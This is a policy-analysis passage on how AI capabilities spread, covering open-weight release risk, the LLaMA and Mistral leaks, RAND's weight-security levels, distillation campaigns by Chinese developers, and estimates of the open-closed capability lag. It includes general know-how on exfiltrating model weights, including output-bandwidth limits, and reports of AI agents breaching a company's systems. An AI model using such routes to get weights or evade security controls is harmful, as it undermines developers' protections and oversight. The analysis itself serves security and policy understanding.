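Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the right measure is marginal risk, the additional harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, earlier open ones or a search engine. This test is sensible because a model that only repeats what is in a library textbook adds little danger, however alarming its answers look.

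OpenAI applied a version of the test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the models. Testing a model with its safeguards removed is surely the right procedure, since someone will remove them after the release.

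Each release raises the baseline for the next. If each of ten releases makes an attack 10 per cent easier than the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, but the attack ends up 2.6 times as easy as it was at the start. Developers could account for this by also comparing each model with what was available at a fixed date, say two years earlier. They would then have to decide how much total risk is acceptable, which is harder than deciding whether their model is slightly more dangerous than another developer's.

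## Leaks, theft and distillation of AI models

Moonshot wanted people to copy K3, but a closed model's capabilities can also spread against its developer's wishes. Someone with lawful access to the weights may leak them, a thief may steal them, or a rival may train its own model on the closed model's answers, which is called distillation.

| | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still needs |
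|---|---|---|
| Leak | A working copy of the weights, though perhaps a compressed or outdated one | Hardware and software to run it |
| Theft | The same, plus code or training notes if the thief takes those too | Hardware and software to run it |
| Distillation | Answers to use as training material | A fairly strong model to start from, chips to train it, and access to the closed model |

### LLaMA

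In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The files spread by torrent, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so removing the files from one website would not stop people from sharing them.

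Meta sent takedown requests to some of the sites involved and kept approving researchers as before. This arrangement was always vulnerable to leaks, because every approved researcher received the complete file. If a thousand people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a file on, the chance that at least one of them will is 63 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for thirty people.

Within a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. A few days later, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. They held back its weights while they talked to Meta. The newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* called this ironic, since bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed Meta's rules. Other people soon rebuilt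 Alpaca from the published recipe.

The article expected openness to do more good than harm. No disaster followed the leak, but LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so this is poor evidence of what would happen if a much stronger model leaked. In July 2023 Meta released the weights of its successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence. The leak may have made that decision easier, because Meta had already lost control of the first version and had seen how much other people did with it.

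### The Mistral leak and later cases

On 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms 'leak' of new open source AI model* reports that people grew suspicious because the model used the same prompt format as those of Mistral, a French developer. Early testers thought it performed as well as or better than Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

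Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed the leak and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The file was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. It carried a watermark, a hidden mark that shows where a copy came from, which may have helped Mistral trace the customer but couldn't prevent downloads. Users converted the compressed weights back to a larger format so that they could fine-tune them.

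Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", as Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024) recounts. He did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model. He could joke about the leak because Mistral had finished the model's main training about four months earlier and had better models coming.

In the best-known later case, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 appeared online in July 2024, a day before Meta was due to publish it, so the leak did even less damage.

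Both LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked through people the developer had trusted with a complete copy. Hargreaves lost control of the jenny in much the same way when he sold a few machines. An AI developer can avoid this by selling access to the model without handing over the file.

### Routes to the weights

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways an attacker might get closer to a model's weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others involve bribery, blackmail, a spy who applies for a job, tampered equipment from a supplier, or an armed break-in. A $180 USB cable, for instance, can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Most of the 38 methods have worked against real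 organisations.

This variety of routes makes models harder to protect, because good protection against one route does little about the others. A company can have excellent software security and still lose its weights because someone left a second copy on a poorly protected server.

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
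|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 8 |

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. Its experts mostly agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the top ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder a determined major state. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number cut to the low tens, which would reduce the risk of a leak, just as sharing LLaMA with thirty researchers instead of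 a thousand would have.

The size of a leading model's weights gives the defender an advantage. If a server sends its customers 10,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, it sends 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a 1.5-terabyte file, about the size of K3, would take more than fourteen months to leave. A developer could therefore severely limit the server's outgoing connection without its customers noticing. But a thief who controlled a thousand such servers could get the file out in about ten hours, so the developer would also have to monitor the total sent by all its servers. RAND's experts disagreed about these limits too. Some thought they were very useful, while others thought they would obstruct legitimate work without stopping a thief.

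A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to use it. RAND mentions computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which an expert might infer from the weights file. Running the model would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

The closest equivalent to stealing a model's weights in the jenny's day was stealing a machine. The owner would have noticed that the jenny was missing, and the thief would have had only one until a joiner built more. Someone who steals weights leaves the original in place and can make as many copies as they have room to store.

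### Know-how is harder to guard

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief one model, which will soon be out of date. A thief who wants to build the next one needs to know how the developer trains its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this knowledge and concludes that it is harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. An employee can reveal a method over dinner or by leaving a screen in view.

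These methods can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend held, a rival that learned two years' worth of improvements at once, having had none of them before, could do the same work with an eighth of the computing.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend dividing up know-how so that few people have all of it. This hinders research, where people get ideas from hearing what their colleagues are doing. They expect security to conflict with productivity more for know-how than for weights, which seems right.

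### How secure developers are

Developers rarely say publicly which RAND security level they meet. Anthropic made one of the fuller public statements in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections for its newest model, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic said the protections should stop most attackers, but it did not promise that they would stop the most sophisticated insiders or a state's highest-priority operations. This level of protection seems roughly equivalent to SL3.

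*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives an outsider's guess that most leading developers are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few may be starting on SL4. The speaker says no public source confirms this. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the highest level into a standard that companies could adopt, while the companies' own security teams try to improve protection without slowing development.

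If the guess is about right, the leading developers can keep out most criminals, but a major intelligence agency that badly wanted a model could probably get it.

### Two incidents in autumn 2026

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in an executive meeting room at one of its San Francisco offices, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). It was plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Investigators say the engineer had asked AI tools about executive rooms and remote recording, and that the device's contents were encrypted, according to Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026).

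Officials believe a listening device found in an OpenAI conference room was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer arrested in the case has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. If the accusation is true, the target was know-how, which even the best security for the weights would not have protected.

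Later in October the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. This took less than twelve hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that the agents reached sales, personnel and IT systems containing meeting notes, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and closed the access the same day, and that nobody had reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside security testers. Cathedral said it had followed normal research standards.

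Both companies have an interest in reassuring the public about their weights, and outsiders can't easily check their claims. Still, Anthropic's account is plausible, because keeping weights away from sales and personnel records is a basic precaution. The internal messages are more worrying than the salaries, because engineers discuss their work in them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would expect methods to leak that way.

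### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

No theft of a leading closed model's weights has been publicly confirmed. The nearest case involved NovelAI, a smaller company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures. In October 2022 it announced that an intruder had broken into its code repositories, and its image models were soon circulating by torrent. The models were adaptations of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download.

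The absence of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. RAND's national security experts said that the great majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies can also keep breaches secret. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, who learned of the breach from a *New York Times* report in July 2024. According to the *Times*, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

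A theft by a state that wanted the model for its own use is the kind least likely to appear in the public record, because a thief who ran stolen weights privately might never be found out. A thief who posted them online would soon be found out, as "Miqu Dev" was.

### Learning from the yarn

Eighteenth-century copiers could learn very little about a spinning machine from its yarn. Crompton's competitors could buy his yarn and examine it closely, but they had to see the mule itself to copy it, just as Peel had needed to see the jenny.

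Distillation comes close to learning from the yarn. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, the "teacher", keeps the good answers, and trains its own model, the "student", to produce similar ones. For a question *x* and the teacher's answer *y*, the training program reduces this quantity:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_S(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer's *t*-th token and $p_S$ is the probability the student assigns to it given the question and the earlier tokens. *L* falls as the student assigns a higher probability to the teacher's wording. A developer that distils its own model can do better by using the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which gives tens of thousands of numbers at each step instead of one. Services that sell closed models usually return only the text.

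A rival can also use the teacher model to grade the student model's work or to set tasks for it to practise on. None of this reveals the teacher's weights or how its developer trained it. The student still acquires some of the teacher's ability, whereas a spinner could not acquire a jenny's ability from its yarn.

A model's outputs can occasionally reveal a small part of the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the complete final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. The method recovers only one of a model's many layers, and OpenAI changed its service to make the attack harder.

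### How much a student gains

Alpaca, the Stanford model built on LLaMA, was an early success for distillation. The researchers obtained 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for under $500 and spent less than $100 on training. In a blind comparison, they preferred Alpaca's answers to the OpenAI model's about half the time.

For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had hardly improved on tests of knowledge and reasoning that the training examples did not cover well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but were often wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a developer would gain more from a better base model than from more imitation.

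Distillation looks much more powerful when the base model is strong and the training data includes the teacher's reasoning. *s1* (2025), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen accelerators. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 27 per cent to 50 per cent, and to 57 per cent when the researchers made it generate longer reasoning. The test has only thirty questions, so the rise to 50 per cent meant seven more correct answers.

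In its January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It trained one copy by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a program rewards correct answers. That copy scored 47 per cent in the same competition. A second copy, trained on examples that DeepSeek had mostly generated with R1, scored 73 per cent, and R1 itself scored 80. Training on a stronger model's worked answers was cheaper than trial and error and produced a higher score.

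These results are mostly for mathematics, where a program can check the answers and discard bad examples, and the student models were much smaller than the leading models. No similarly clean public experiment has trained a leading-size model with and without a rival's answers, so the size of the gain for such models is largely a guess.

Distillation transfers little that isn't in the teacher model's answers. A few million answers can't hold the broad factual knowledge that a model gets from trillions of tokens of text. Safeguards may not transfer either, because a rival that wants coding skill has no reason to collect the teacher's refusals of dangerous requests.

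### Anthropic's account and the advisory

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
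| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis and using computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

Anthropic says it traced the traffic partly through technical details that matched particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is fairly persuasive evidence of deliberate copying, but it doesn't show how much the copying improved the companies' models.

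The volume of text suggests that distillation could have supplied a great deal of material for fine-tuning K3 but could not have replaced the rest of its training. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, 16 million answers come to 32 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $480,000, very little compared with the cost of training a leading model. But 32 billion tokens is only about a thousandth of the 30 trillion assumed earlier for K3's training.

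DeepSeek's share was small even by that standard, at less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1. But Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement from a thousand good examples, so the number of examples alone is a poor guide to how much a model gains from them.

Lawfare mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that used 100,000 queries. In April the White House warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July it accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, while praising distillation in general as vital to open innovation (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). It objected to secret, large-scale distillation meant to take American companies' technology.

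The fullest official account is a joint advisory published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The three US security agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from other models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of the extracted data.

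The advisory contains some apparent errors. It says DeepSeek drew on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but both American models came out in the second half of 2025, after R1's release that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence.

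Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot began selling K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is long enough to fine-tune a model on another model's answers, but K3's main training must have been finished or nearly finished when Fable 5 came out. Training on Fable 5's answers may have made K3 noticeably better at particular tasks, but it can't have been the source of most of K3's capabilities.

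### How much of the catching up it explains

At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, US officials complained to Chinese regulators about distillation. The regulators replied that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they promised nothing specific. This account comes from a US official quoted in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne.

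Distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. The complaint is about whose model a company distils and how it gets access. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, but breaking those terms is not the same as stealing a trade secret.

Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and made 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it as often as it likes. An earlier Reuters review of more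 than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers were also training defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

A US official told Reuters that the US government regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's view is closer to the government's. It says that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that people wrongly take this progress as proof that chip controls have failed.

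Anthropic, which supports chip controls and sells the models in question, and Chinese developers, who would like credit for their own work, both have a stake in this argument. The evidence somewhat favors crediting the Chinese developers' own work. Distillation probably gave several Chinese models a good part of their skill at reasoning and coding, and sooner than they would otherwise have had it. But a company needs a strong base model to benefit much, and it has to build that with its own engineers and chips. DeepSeek and others have also published training methods that developers elsewhere adopted, and they could not have copied those methods from a closed model's answers.

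If Chinese developers could no longer buy answers from American models, they could distill the best open-weight models instead, including one another's. Those models are weaker than the leading closed ones, so the developers' progress would slow, but by less than one might expect from the amount of distillation now going on.

### Stopping distillation

To guard against distillation, a developer can check who its customers are, look for unusual patterns of questions, share information with other companies, and show customers less of a model's reasoning. Each of these helps somewhat, but a single distilling request looks like ordinary work. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

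Even a good detector can flag more honest customers than distillers when distillers are rare. Suppose a service has ten million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of the rest. The detector would flag 22,800 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers.

That matters for one of the three actions the US agencies recommend, which is to alter answers subtly when a company suspects distillation. A distiller who doesn't notice will train on bad material, but an honest customer suspected by mistake may also miss the change and put a slightly wrong answer into a contract or a piece of software. A customer whose account is banned by mistake at least knows about it and can complain.

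## How long open models take to match closed ones, and what the delay is worth

Distillation, published research and their own engineering help open-weight developers catch up with the leading closed models. The time this takes is called the open-closed lag. Most estimates for 2026 fall between two and seven months, but the same open model can look three months behind on one test and seven on another.

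### Measuring the lag

Researchers need one scale for both open and closed models. A single test, or benchmark, doesn't work over several years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones get nearly all of them right. Research groups therefore combine many benchmarks into an index, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

If an open model with score *S* comes out on date *D*, and *T*(*S*) is the date on which a closed model first scored *S* or more, then:

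$$\text{lag} = D - T(S)$$

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, a predecessor of K3, on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. These are some of the closed models that came out before it:

| Closed model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |

GPT-5 falls just short of 151.6, so the first match is Gemini 3 Pro, and K2.6's lag is 153 days, or five months.

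A small error in the score can change the lag a lot. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, its match would have been GPT-5 and the lag would have been more than eight months, while a score two points higher would have made the lag a little over four months. Epoch's error range for K2.6's score is 148 to 159, so the lag of any one model is very uncertain, and an average over several models is more useful.

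### What the estimates are

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by three months on average, with the best open models about 7 points behind. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points.

The lag in months and the gap in points don't fit together very well. The leading closed models gained about 8 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so an open model 8 points behind would seem to be about eight months behind, twice Epoch's average. Perhaps Epoch counts an open model as level once its score is close enough. Whatever the reason, four months may be on the low side.

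Other estimates use an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind at its release. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

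After a release, the lag grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. The lag for K3.1 Pro had reached 93 days by 3 December. Mozilla describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle, so it will look smaller just after a big open release than a month later.

Over a longer period, the lag has varied considerably. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, identified the 23 open models, from 324, that each beat every earlier open model. Their lag ranged from 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, to 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026.

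*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a line through such figures in June and found that the lag would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin did not really believe this, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure was 93 days.

Using data from the evaluator METR, Mozilla compared models by the length of task they can complete half the time, and estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. In Mozilla's fit, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Dborin's line is a good reason not to count on that.

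### The lag in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months for the best open models of spring and early summer 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about twenty machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about twenty hours. Open models were further behind on the network attack, where a model has to follow a plan for a long time. Nobody defends the simulated network, so the network results show what a model can do against an easy target.

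GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. The third row of the table comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
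| CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Nearly 7 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag varied even more. It had the smallest lag on yaroslavvb's list and was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking.

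Later tests of other models also found lags of about seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index that measures hacking ability, and found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, performed as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

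### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement about the delay comes from whether developers can see the test questions. Around mid-2026, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on nine benchmarks with public questions, and about 8 to 10 months behind on eight benchmarks with private or partly private questions.

Questions and answers from public tests end up on the internet, and so in the text that models learn from. A developer can also keep training changes that raise its score on a well-known test, without looking at the answers. Closed developers do this too, but open ones have more reason to, since a high public score is their main advertisement. CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below Claude Opus 4.6 on a test free of leaked questions, although Z.ai had claimed better results.

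The figure from private benchmarks may be somewhat too high. Some testers run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score. A few private benchmarks were also not fully hidden from the developers of closed models. OpenAI, for example, had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

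Still, real work is more like a private test than a public one, because nobody has published the answers. Six to ten months is therefore probably a better guess than three for how long an open model will take to match a closed one at a new job.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* to using one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what people cared about when they made it. DeepSeek's R1 did very well on the tests of early 2025, but they think nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas people do use GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 for coding. If they are right, open models' lag in usefulness shrank more between 2025 and 2026 than the indexes suggest.

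The estimates also depend on the starting date. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, and points out that developers may have had equally good private models earlier. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public, nine weeks before it launched Claude Fable 5. If Mythos Preview would have scored as high as Fable 5, then Amazon's Ergo, which matched Fable 5 after 175 days, was 238 days behind Anthropic. The extra nine weeks don't matter to a customer choosing between models, but they should matter a great deal to a government that wants to know how long a dangerous capability has existed before people can download it.

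### Looking backward and looking forward

All these estimates measure how long ago a closed model reached the level of today's best open model, but policymakers mostly want to know how long it will take an open model to match today's best closed one.

The two answers are the same only if open developers keep catching up at the same speed. The backward figure can hide a slowdown because it includes only the gaps that open models have closed. If a closed model gained an ability eleven months ago and no open model has it yet, that gap is at least eleven months, but the average leaves it out. An estimate of hospital stays based only on patients who have already gone home would miss the longest stays in the same way.

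On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had a score of 368 on the index Raschka used, and K3.1 Pro had 337. The 93-day lag is how long open models took to reach 337 after closed models did, and we can't use it to predict when an open model will reach 368.

### Rival inventors and copies

The lag between closed and open models is the time it takes one developer to match another's model without having a copy of it. In the history of the jenny, the comparable people were rival inventors such as Thomas Highs, not the joiners who built thousands of jennies after seeing one.

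Open models are perhaps four to seven months behind closed ones, and that lag is how long people wait for a model they can copy. It isn't comparable to the seventeen to twenty-two months in which the number of jennies doubled, because the doubling time measures how quickly people made copies. The two figures therefore don't show that AI spreads several times as fast as the jenny did. In AI, the copying starts when the lag ends, and for Kimi K3 it took hours.

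The proper comparison would be the time between Hargreaves' first good jenny and the first equally good machine by someone who had never seen his. Nobody knows how long that was, because copies spread too soon for anyone to need to invent the jenny again. The few clues conflict. If Highs's supporters were right, he had a jenny at about the same time as Hargreaves or earlier, and the lag was zero. But Imbert de St Paul had still not guessed the mechanism when he first saw a jenny in 1777, more than ten years after Hargreaves built his.

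Rival AI developers can copy more easily than Imbert could. They can question a closed model as much as they like and train on its answers. They read many of the same papers, and their researchers change jobs. Closed developers also catch up with one another quickly. AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability in two models released sixteen days apart in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That was hardly enough time for OpenAI to copy Anthropic. More likely, both companies were working on the same problem with similar means, as several inventors of spinning machines were in the 1760s.

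### The falling cost of a given capability

A capability can also spread because it gets cheaper, even if nobody copies or steals anything. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two.

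Some costs have fallen much faster than that. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

A full attempt at attacking AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open models. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but an attacker could make seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

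These are the costs of running a model, but the cost of training one to a given level also falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, in which more people can afford to train a model of a given ability, and a performance effect, in which everyone, including the leader, gets more for the same money.

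Suppose a leader can spend $1 billion on training and a follower $10 million, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls tenfold a year. After two years, the follower can afford the leader's original capability. But by then the leader's $1 billion buys what would have cost $100 billion at the start, so the follower is still two years behind. Dangerous capabilities can therefore become widely available even while the leading companies keep their lead, and those companies will usually be the first to discover the dangers.

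Gradual reductions in the computing needed to train a model don't seem to explain most of the catching up, though. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scored 148, with about an eleventh of the computing OpenAI had used for GPT-5 less than six months earlier. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every eight months, as in the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, six months should have saved Moonshot only about 40 per cent. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative and K2.5 scored nearly two points lower, but the estimated saving is much larger than 40 per cent. Distillation may account for part of it, and later companies may also need less computing because they can skip experiments that the first company had to run.

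### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic described it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organisations, which were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own and other important software.

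In a review for Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) concluded from public evidence that Mythos' jump in ability to exploit flaws was real and put it about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

Anthropic says the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In July, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that vulnerability disclosures had spiked after Mythos, which it took as a sign that AI was finding vulnerabilities on a large scale.

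These numbers are impressive, but somebody still has to write a fix for each flaw, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. Some of the 10,000 flaws would also have been found anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, and that a security company, Aisle, said its own AI system beat Mythos in several tests.

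### Has an open model caught up with Mythos Preview?

The average lag can't be used to predict when open models would match Mythos Preview. Adding four to seven months to April 2026 gives a date between August and November. But if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, open developers might need those extra months too, and would then not match it until between March and June 2027. AISI warned in its report that its estimate was no guide to when open models would repeat this jump. The only way to find out was to test open models as they came out.

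Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Outside security partners took part in the testing. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

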